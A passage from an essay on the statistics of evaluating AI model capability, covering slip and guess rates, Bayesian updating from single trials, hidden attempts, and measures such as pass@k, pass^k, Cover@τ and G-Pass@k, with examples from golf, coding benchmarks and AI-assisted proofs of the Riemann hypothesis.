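Careful evaluators already average over seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on short maths tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. With enough samples, the choice of seed hardly matters. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), each score is an average over 32 samples per question, and the standard deviation of these averages across three seeds was only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

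Some recent definitions of capability include reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of answering a question if its probability of success is above a threshold, which is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over prompts as well as queries and requires the result to be well above a baseline. Averaging over prompts helps predict how a model will do with ordinary users, but it can hide a capability that depends on the right conditions. If we averaged Mary's results over every kind of music, we might conclude that she couldn't memorise a pack of cards.

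Harding and Sharadin suggest that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. If a company sells an assistant with a fixed random seed, that seed would then count as part of the model. But if the company chose the seed because it did well on seven test problems, it will probably do no better than any other seed on customers' problems.

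## What can be inferred from one failed or one successful sample?

An evaluator with enough time can run a model on hundreds of seeds and compare its success rate with the rate she counts as reliable. But often she has only one result, which may be a failure despite ability, like Austin's missed putt, or a success without it, like the lucky dart. How much she can conclude depends on how likely such failures and successes are.

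### Slips and guesses

People who design school tests have the same problem with pupils. One of their statistical models, called DINA (for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), goes back to work by Haertel in 1984 and by Junker and Sijtsma in 2001, according to *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025). For each question, the examiner lists the skills that it requires. The "and" means that a pupil needs all of them, so someone who can add single digits but can't carry lacks what 38 + 23 requires. Let η be 1 if the pupil has every skill on the list and 0 if she lacks any. Without noise, she would answer correctly exactly when η = 1. With noise,

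P(correct) = 1 − s if η = 1, and P(correct) = g if η = 0.

Here s is the slip rate, the probability that someone who has the skills gets the question wrong, and g is the guess rate, the probability that someone who lacks them gets it right. Austin's miss was a slip, and the lucky bull was a guess. The word "guess" is slightly misleading, because g covers every way of being marked right without the skills, including copying and marking errors.

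Under DINA, a pupil either has a skill or lacks it, and all pupils with the skills a question requires have the same slip rate on it. These assumptions are crude for a class of thirty. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which analyses a physics test, uses a generalised version in which having only some of the skills can raise a student's chance of answering correctly. An evaluator testing one model on one task needs this refinement less.

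If the conditional analysis were right about specific ability, the slip and guess rates would both be zero for anyone who tried, and one trial would always settle the matter. An examiner who allows for slips and guesses accepts that one trial may not settle it. She counts a slip as a failure by someone who has the general ability, and she can do this without deciding whether that person could have succeeded that time, as Austin claimed he could have with his putt.

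Pupils also learn between questions. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill and updates it after every answer. Besides the slip and guess rates, it uses the probability that she had mastered the skill at the start and the probability that she learns it between questions. *StanBKT* (2026) also includes a probability of forgetting. A language model's weights don't change between runs, so the evaluator can set the probabilities of learning and forgetting to zero and use only the rule for updating the probability of mastery.

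### What one result does to the odds

Let L be the probability, before the trial, that the model has the capability. The revised probabilities, as *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives them, are

P(able | success) = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g],

P(able | failure) = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

A model can succeed either by having the capability and not slipping, or by lacking it and guessing right. The first formula takes the probability that the model has the capability and succeeds, and divides it by the total probability of success. The second does the same for failure.

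The formulas are simpler as odds, meaning the probability that the model is able divided by the probability that it isn't. P(not able | success) has the same denominator as P(able | success), with (1 − L)g on top, so the denominators cancel when we divide one by the other:

odds after a success = odds before × (1 − s)/g,

odds after a failure = odds before × s/(1 − g).

Statisticians call the two multipliers likelihood ratios. If able and unable models succeed equally often, both ratios are 1 and the sample doesn't change the odds.

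Suppose our engineer wants help with repairs and will check each one herself. She decides that "able" means a success rate of 60 percent and "not able" means 5 percent, so s = 0.4 and g = 0.05. She starts from even odds between the two. If the model fails, she multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability that it is able falls to about 30 percent. If it succeeds, she multiplies them by 0.6/0.05, or 12, and the probability rises to about 92 percent.

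Her colleague wants to leave the model running overnight with nobody checking. He counts it as able if it succeeds 99 percent of the time and not able if it succeeds 50 percent of the time, so s = 0.01 and g = 0.5. If he starts at even odds, a failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which leaves a probability of about 2 percent that the model is able. A success multiplies them by only 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, which raises the probability to about 66 percent.

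The engineer and her colleague can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same failed run. The stricter the claim, the more one failure counts against it, because a model that meets a strict standard hardly ever fails. The colleague also learns less from one success than the engineer does, because even the models he would reject succeed half the time.

His 2 percent depends on how he defined "not able". If it had meant a 90 percent success rate, the probability of "able" after the failure would have been about 9 percent. The starting odds matter too. Someone who was 90 percent sure beforehand that the model was able would still be 79 percent sure after a failure under the engineer's definitions, but only 15 percent sure under her colleague's.

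The engineer's model first failed and then succeeded on the same prompt with a new seed. If the two runs are independent, she can multiply the ratios. For her, 0.42 × 12 is about 5, so the probability that the model is able in her sense is about 83 percent. For her colleague, 0.02 × 1.98 is about 0.04, so the probability is about 4 percent. He would need six successes after the failure for the odds to be better than even.

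### A miss after a long record

Hill reports in *The Golfer's Journal* that players on the PGA Tour, the main American men's circuit, attempted 95,020 putts from 18 inches between 2004 and 2021 and missed 192. That is a slip rate of about 0.2 percent, or one in 495.

Suppose an able golfer misses one such putt in 495 and an unable one misses half. If we know nothing about a golfer and start from even odds that she is able, a single miss lowers the probability to 0.4 percent. But suppose we first saw her hole 20 putts from the same distance. Each of these almost doubles the odds, so they rise to about a million to one. The miss then divides them by about 250, which leaves them at about 4,000 to one in favour of her being able.

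This is why nobody concluded that In-Kyung Kim couldn't hole short putts when she missed a 14-inch putt that would have won her the 2012 Kraft Nabisco Championship. According to Hill, the ball ran round the whole rim of the cup and came back towards her, and she lost the play-off. The slip rate from the men's tour is only a rough guide to hers, but a player who needs a 14-inch putt to win a major championship has clearly holed a great many short putts.

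The calculation assumes that her ability was the same before and after the earlier putts. A golfer can lose her nerve, and putts she holed last year can't rule that out. Kim won a tournament in 2016 and three in 2017, including the Women's British Open, which is some evidence that she hadn't lost her nerve for good. Similarly, an AI company may put a different model behind the same name. The old model's successes would then be weaker evidence about the new one, however many there were.

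### Bounds without starting odds

An evaluator who doesn't want to pick starting odds can ask which success rates her results rule out. The usual method is to reject a rate if results at least as extreme as hers would be very unlikely at that rate. At 95 percent confidence, the risk of rejecting the true rate is at most 5 percent.

Suppose the model succeeds in its only trial. If she splits the 5 percent equally between success rates that are too low and those that are too high, she can reject only rates below 2.5 percent, since at any higher rate the model had more than a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding. A single failure similarly excludes only rates above 97.5 percent. Every rate between 2.5 and 97.5 percent is therefore compatible with either result.

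Sometimes only one end of the range matters, and she can use the whole 5 percent there. Suppose the model fails 20 times in a row and she wants to know how good it might still be. At a success rate of p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20, which drops to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A model that fails all 20 trials may still have a success rate of up to about 14 percent. For example, a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 trials about 12 percent of the time.

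It takes far more trials to show that a success rate is very high. To support a rate of at least t with n successes in a row, an evaluator needs t^n to be no more than 0.05. Five successes are enough for 50 percent and 29 for 90 percent, but 99 percent takes 299, or 473 trials if one of them fails. If Austin had holed 49 of 50 putts in his further experiments, his observed rate would have been 98 percent, but the results would have supported only a rate of at least about 91 percent.

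These bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. Twenty failures with one prompt don't limit how well the model might do with a better one, and twenty runs with the same seed amount to one trial.

They also require that the evaluator would have counted the trial whatever the result. Suppose we choose one throw by the hopeless darts player in advance, and it happens to be his one bull. We would wrongly conclude that he hits the bull more than 2.5 percent of the time, but we would make this mistake extremely rarely, because almost all his throws miss. If instead a friend tells us about a throw because it hit the bull, we will make the mistake every time we hear such a story.

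### When nobody could have guessed

The ratio for a success, (1 − s)/g, is at most 1/g. Someone who picks at random among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer multiplies the odds by at most 4, which raises a probability of 50 percent to at most 80 percent. With a yes-or-no question, the limit is 67 percent. Moving from even odds to 1,000 to one takes at least five correct answers to four-choice questions, or ten to yes-or-no questions.

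The guess rate of a coding task depends on the tests. Suppose the engineer's tests accept one wrong repair in ten. A model that always writes wrong repairs will then pass about 10 percent of the time, so one pass can raise the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of at most 10. Tests that accept fewer wrong repairs would make each success more informative.

A long computer-checked proof is at the other extreme. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

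*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. If a guesser had, absurdly, an even chance of getting each line right, the chance of getting them all right would be 2^−76,000, a decimal with more than 22,000 zeros after the point. Using Lean to check each line along the way would improve the odds. But Lean can check only whether a line is valid, not whether it leads towards the Riemann hypothesis, and people had been looking for a proof of that for 167 years.

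A system that can't prove the theorem might still have passed by some other route, for instance by proving a different statement or exploiting a fault in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with these possibilities in turn:

1. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
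2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
4. Several checking programs, some by outside contributors in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

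The checkers worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checks. Rubinstein ran separate checks of the original proof and the short version, and both passed. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug.

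The guess rate is therefore so close to zero that the starting odds hardly matter. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 1 in 2,000 chance that Alpöge and Claude could prove the hypothesis, and that even if they could, only one attempt in 100 would succeed. If the guess rate is one in a billion, which is very generous, one success multiplies the odds by ten million, to about 5,000 to one in favour.

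### Whose ability the proof shows

Alpöge, Claude and Lean produced the proof together, so it demonstrates their combined ability. Alpöge chose the line of attack. In his announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting and steering towards a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." On this account, Claude did things that Alpöge couldn't have done alone, working from a starting point he had found. We can't tell from the proof whether Claude would have succeeded without him, or with a less expert partner.

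An earlier attempt is relevant to this question but may not settle it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member who is not a mathematician had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he mostly sent encouragement. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann said they all do, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent.

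Claude failed without a mathematician in August and succeeded with one, Alpöge, in November, but other things had changed too. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, which wasn't available in August, and the two attempts may not have used the same version of Claude. With one failure and one success under such different conditions, nobody can say how much of the change was due to Alpöge.

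The August failure was also weak evidence that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis alone. Suppose "able" means that one serious attempt in 100 would succeed, which would be remarkable for such a famous problem. The slip rate is then 0.99, and a failure lowers the probability that Claude is able from 50 percent to only 49.7 percent. If the 650 ideas had been independent attempts, their failure would have been strong evidence against a 1 percent success rate, since the chance of 650 failures would have been about 1 in 700. But the ideas all came from one model, given one request in one session, so anything unhelpful about that session could have spoiled all of them.

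### Attempts that nobody reports

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. In 3,000 attempts it is 95 percent. A developer who runs the model that often will probably have a success to publish, and it will look the same as one from a model that succeeded on its first attempt.

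Suppose an "able" model succeeds on 60 percent of attempts and an "unable" one on 0.1 percent. One success in a single attempt multiplies the odds that the model is able by 600, which takes even odds to 99.8 percent. Suppose instead that the developer made 1,000 attempts and says only that the model succeeded. An able model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, and an unable one would do so 63 percent of the time. The report therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, which takes even odds to 61 percent. In effect, the developer has reported success at pass@1000, which requires just one success in 1,000 attempts, and readers have taken it for success on a single attempt. If the developer adds that the other 999 attempts failed, readers can see that the model doesn't succeed 60 percent of the time.

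Hidden attempts matter less for judging whether a checked proof was a fluke, because if a guess succeeds with a probability like 2^−76,000, even a million guesses have practically no chance of success. But they matter just as much for estimating the success rate. We know that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but not how often a similar effort on a comparable problem would succeed.

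Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and complain that readers often don't know the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. So they fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and five models each had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

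OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems in October 2026 and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also publishing the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts this number at about 4,000, of which the release covers 372, or 9 percent. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If the model had one run at each problem, 6 percent estimates its average success rate per run. If it had several, the rate per run is lower.

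The same release shows why proofs need checking. Leech and colleagues counted three proofs that OpenAI had already withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results, but at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Without that check, a proof may be correct but prove a different statement from the one intended. Lean's users later excluded this possibility, among others, for the Riemann hypothesis.

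A developer can also select the problem. With thousands of open problems to choose from, AI companies may have been solving famous ones that happen to be easy for a machine. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replies that this can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had been naming it as the test for decades. That is a good reply about the choice of problem, but we can't infer the number of attempts from it.

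Selection also distorts the evidence from failures. Kim's putt is famous because professionals hardly ever miss from that distance, but someone who knew golf only from clips of such misses would think they were common. People share a model's silliest answers but not the thousands of sensible ones, so a collection of shared answers is a poor basis for estimating how often the model slips.

### One run over many tasks

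A fixed list of tasks solves the problem of hidden attempts, but evaluators often run each task only once. As with the two models that both averaged 70, a score of 50 out of 100 may come from a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give an example with unequal weights in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. An agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task and 80 percent on another, and the first comes up three times as often. Its average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which isn't its success rate on either task. The tour's rate of one miss in 495 is also an average, over hundreds of players and every kind of green, and may not be any golfer's exact rate.

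The usual error bar doesn't help either. If the evaluator treats her tasks as a random draw from a larger population, Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance of the score is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, ρ the success rate on a task, E the average over the population and τ² the variance of ρ from task to task. With N = 1 this always comes to μ(1 − μ)/M, where μ is the average of ρ. For 100 tasks and an average of 50 percent, the standard error is therefore 5 points, whether every task has a rate of 50 percent or half have 100 and half have zero.

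A second run with new seeds would tell her much more. If the model has a rate of 50 percent on every task, it should now succeed on about 25 of the 50 tasks it failed, and fail on about 25 of those it solved. If its rates are all 100 or zero, nothing will change. For a task with success rate ρ, two runs give different results with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). So if d is the share of tasks on which the two runs differ, she can estimate the variance of the rates as

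τ² ≈ μ − μ² − d/2.

When μ is 0.5, this has its largest possible value, 0.25, if the runs never differ, and is zero if they differ on half the tasks. If they differed on 20 of the 100 tasks, it would be 0.15, which suggests that the model almost always succeeds on some tasks, almost always fails on others and is inconsistent on the rest. More runs would show which tasks belong to each group. But as Milletarì and Kundu stress, no number of runs on these tasks would remove the uncertainty about tasks outside the list.

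The Erdős problems show that one run can reveal much more about an average than about a single task. If we count each 300-dollar budget as one trial, four of the models each failed all 68 problems. At 95 percent confidence, each one's average success rate on these problems is below about 4.3 percent. But for a single problem taken alone, one failure excludes only success rates above 95 percent. At most one of the 68 problems could have a rate that high, since a model would fail both of two such problems less than once in 400 times.

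As with Ann's and Ben's parking, the engineer can't tell from the average whether a failed task is worth retrying. If her fault was among the 50 tasks the model failed, another run has an even chance of success when the model's success rate is 50 percent on every task, and no chance when its rate on each task is either 100 percent or zero.

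## What do success in any of k attempts and success in all k attempts measure?

If the engineer runs her model several times on every task, she can see which tasks it always solves, which it never solves and which it solves now and then. To compare it with another model, she has to boil those results down to a score. One common score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Another is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

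pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

pass^k = p^k.

With a single attempt, both equal p, but they soon differ widely as attempts are added. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, imagine an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70 percent of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34.3 percent chance of succeeding every time.

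### From writing code to serving customers

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to judge programs that write programs. They generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted the measure for Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python, and tested it on 164 problems they had written by hand. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts per problem.

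For three of these problems, Chen and colleagues give the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for unscrambling a piece of text. The two measures follow from these rates:

| Success rate in one attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 35% |
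| 0.17 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% | nearly 0 |

At 100 attempts, pass@k no longer distinguishes the first problem from the second, though Codex usually solved one and usually failed the other. With pass^10, the second and third problems look alike.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for agents that deal with customers. The agent works for an imaginary shop or airline, a second language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. Success in every attempt matters here because a shop can't discard a conversation in which its agent refunded the wrong order, the way a programmer can discard 99 bad programs and keep the good one. On the shop's tasks, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded about 61 percent of the time,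 but its pass^8 was about 25 percent.

That is much more than 0.61^8, which is about 2 percent, because pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of p^k over the tasks, and GPT-4o was far more dependable on some tasks than on others. Our two models that both average 70 on 100 tasks show the same effect. The one that always solves 70 tasks and never solves the rest scores 70 percent on both pass@3 and pass^3, while the one with a success rate of 0.7 on every task scores 97.3 and 34.3 percent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) measures this consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@k, which gives 1 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The ratio would also be 1 for a model that always solved one task and never solved any other, so it needs to appear beside a score for how much the model can do.

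The averaging also affects what pass^8 means for a business. GPT-4o's 25 percent is the chance that it serves eight customers correctly when they all bring the same request, picked at random from the list. If each customer's request is picked separately, as is usual in most shops, the chance is only 0.61^8, or 2 percent, because the eight requests are much more likely to include a hard one.

### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

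The engineer doesn't know p. She knows that c of her n runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues give an estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues give the matching one for pass^k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The second formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain nothing but successes. Each set consists of k separate attempts, so it has a probability of p^k of being all successes, and the average over the sets must have the same expected value. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased, because it would be right on average if she repeated the whole evaluation many times.

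A simpler method substitutes c/n for p and estimates pass^k as (c/n)^k. El Filali and Bedar define the measure this way. The two formulas can give very different estimates. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, consider the chance of eight successes in a row for an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The unbiased formula gives 1/45, or 2.2 percent, while the simpler one gives 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent. The estimate of pass@8 is 100 percent, because only two runs failed and any eight of the ten must therefore include a success.

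The simple estimate is too high on average. It amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same success can count several times. The size of the error depends on how p^k curves upwards. If the true success rate is 0.8, and half of all evaluations observe 0.7 and the other half 0.9, the observed rates are right on average. But their eighth powers are 5.8 and 43.0 percent, which average 24.4 percent instead of 16.8. The curve for pass@k bends the other way, so the simple estimate is too low. After one success in ten runs, for example, it gives a pass@5 of 41 percent, while the unbiased formula gives 50.

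An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. With ten runs and k = 8, the unbiased formula can give only four values: 100 percent after ten successes, 20 percent after nine, 2.2 percent after eight, and zero after seven or fewer. If the true success rate is 80 percent, these estimates average 16.8 percent, which is correct, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The simple estimate averages 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 29 points, so it isn't much use either. Agarwal and colleagues later ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of several tasks. On one task, the estimate of pass^8 was 23 percent with some simulated customers, after 14 successes, and 50 percent with others, after 15.

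They also interpret the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 16.8 percent. But ten trials can't establish that rate, so it would be better to report a range. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate and updates those probabilities after the runs. If all rates are equally likely at the start, 8 successes in 10 give a 95 percent range for the success rate of 48 to 94 percent. The corresponding range for pass^8 is 0.3 to 61 percent.

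### Being able to do everything, or nothing

As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any success rate above zero. So if "the model can do it" means that pass@k is high for some large enough k, a model can do anything it has any chance of doing. This is the sense of "can" that requires success in only one accessible world, except that the worlds are now different series of random draws. In this sense, Kenny's hopeless darts player can hit the bull, and UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws every token at random, can do sums, translate Homer and prove the Riemann hypothesis. UNIFORM would need about 1.7 billion attempts for an even chance of getting one two-digit sum right.

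By contrast, pass^k approaches zero as k grows for any success rate below 1. A golfer who holes 98 percent of his short putts has an 85 percent chance of holing eight in a row but almost no chance of holing 500 in a row. If the ability to hole short putts required a high pass^k for every k, only a golfer who never missed would have it. Austin thought human abilities were liable to fail now and then, but under this standard an ability by definition never fails.

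Both measures are reasonable with a moderate k, which sets a rough threshold for each. For pass@k the threshold is a success rate of about 1 in k, since the score falls quickly for models that succeed much less often than that. For pass^k it is a failure rate of about 1 in k. Raising k therefore makes pass@k more lenient and pass^k stricter. By choosing k, an evaluator decides how often a model must succeed to score well, perhaps without noticing.

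The best conditions for a model can depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. So if a capability requires success under *some* background conditions, as Harding and Sharadin propose, the evaluator has to know how many attempts the model gets before looking for those conditions.

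### Stating the threshold openly

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure with an explicit threshold. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ, so with τ = 0.8 it counts the tasks that the model solves at least 80 percent of the time. This is very close to applying Jaster's success view, on which an ability is a sufficiently high rate of success, to each task separately.

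Dragoi and colleagues show that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares. For one task with success rate p, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the area under the curve k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between τ = 0 and τ = p. Averaging over all the tasks gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ,

where G(τ) is Cover@τ and the integral runs from 0 to 1. When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight. When k is 100, thresholds below 5 percent have more than 99 percent of the weight, so pass@100 tells us almost nothing about whether a model can solve a task half the time. The same reasoning works for pass^k with the weights kτ^(k−1), which pile up at the other end: at k = 100, thresholds above 95 percent have more than 99 percent of the weight.

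In one experiment, they trained copies of a small model with several methods and tested them on five kinds of maths problem that were harder than or different from the training problems. Two of the methods, GRPO and GSPO, produced nearly the same average success rate, 17.9 and 18.0 percent. The GRPO model solved more of the problems at least a fifth of the time (22.7 percent against 20.3), but the GSPO model solved more of them at least four-fifths of the time (15.4 percent against 12.0). Someone who can check answers and retry might prefer the GRPO model, but anyone who can't would prefer the GSPO model.

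Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, had already proposed a measure that keeps k and adds a threshold. Their G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts succeed:

G-Pass@k = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j),

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. If τ is so small that one success is enough, this is pass@k, and if τ is 1, it is pass^k. Values in between allow for the occasional slip. They asked models from 2024 the same competition and examination questions 48 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 59 percent correctly when the program always took the likeliest token, and Mistral Large answered 42 percent. But the estimated chance of 16 correct answers out of 16, averaged over the questions, was 31 percent for Gemini and 33 percent for Mistral. The order of the two models depended on how many slips the measure forgave.

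G-Pass@k gives credit more gradually than Cover@τ. Suppose the standard is at least eight successes in ten attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.7 meets it 38 percent of the time, one at 0.8 meets it 68 percent of the time, and one at 0.9 meets it 93 percent of the time. Cover@0.8 gives the first model no credit and the other two full credit. A sharp cutoff is easier to explain but also easier to apply wrongly, because after ten runs an evaluator often can't tell a success rate of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

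We can't tell from either measure which threshold to use, and as we saw with Ted Williams's batting, no single one suits every task. An evaluator can leave the choice to her readers by publishing Cover@τ for every τ, as Dragoi and colleagues do. But anyone deciding whether to use the model must still choose a threshold.

### Does success in many attempts mark the limit of what a model can do?

Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This training makes models much better at maths and coding. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the "base" models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On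 one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

This treats pass@k at a large k as the boundary of a model's capability. Yue and colleagues admit that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but reply that the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. They also checked for lucky guesses by looking at the hardest maths questions that the base model got right at least once. At least one answer had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions on an easy test and five of six on a harder one. That is good evidence that the base model's rare successes on those questions weren't just luck.

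The answers to other tests are easier to guess. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values, and a base model solved every question given 8,192 attempts. Someone picking one of the 30 values at random each time would have a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. On a harder version of these questions, the base model beat the trained ones at very large k, but its lead depended on problems it solved in fewer than about one in 40 attempts.

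Even when guessing plays no part, a fall in pass@k at a large k can mean that a solution has become rarer, not impossible. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares pass@256 before and after training, and describes a fall as a smaller "reachable set". But if training lowers the success rate on a problem from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, pass@256 drops from 99 to 23 percent. This is a loss to anyone who would have made 256 attempts, but the model can still reach the solution.

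Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tried to answer this question for agents that use tools. They point out that such an agent has two limits, the number of attempts and the number of times it may use its tools in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality, and more attempts with one search each can't replace the second search. So they measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of searching.

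Zhai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions and ran it 64 times on each test question. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the base model did slightly better with one attempt, scoring 36.3 percent against the trained model's 33.5 percent. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. This is the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. On maths problems, both models solved 84 out of 100, but the training included no maths, so that result is little evidence of whether training on maths would have helped.

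The evidence for expansion is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the trained model didn't. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would have happened 22 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues also say the base model couldn't solve those five questions with any number of attempts, but 64 failures aren't enough to establish that, since a model with a 2 percent success rate fails 64 times in a row about 27 percent of the time.

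Their definition has a deeper problem. It places a question within a model's capability if PASS@(k,T) stays above zero as k grows without limit. Unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens, every answer has some probability, so every question lies within every model's capability and training has nothing to expand. If the program does cut them off, the boundary depends on the cutoff, which is a setting and not part of the model. They explain the improvement as training shifting probability towards strategies that the base model already had. Raising a success rate from 1 to 10 percent is an increase in reliability, but at k = 64 it would look like a new capability, because PASS rises from 47 to nearly 100 percent.

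In Zhai and colleagues' results, raising T, the number of search rounds allowed, lowered the base model's score on questions that compare two things. It succeeded 31.6 percent of the time with two rounds and 18.6 percent with five. Each figure comes from 6,400 runs, so chance can't explain the gap. This contradicts their argument that more searches can never lower the score because the agent can ignore the ones it doesn't need. Perhaps the agent kept searching when it should have answered. It *could* have stopped after two rounds, since nothing prevented it, but the score depends on what it did. With 64 attempts at each question, it solved 82 of the 100 questions under either limit.

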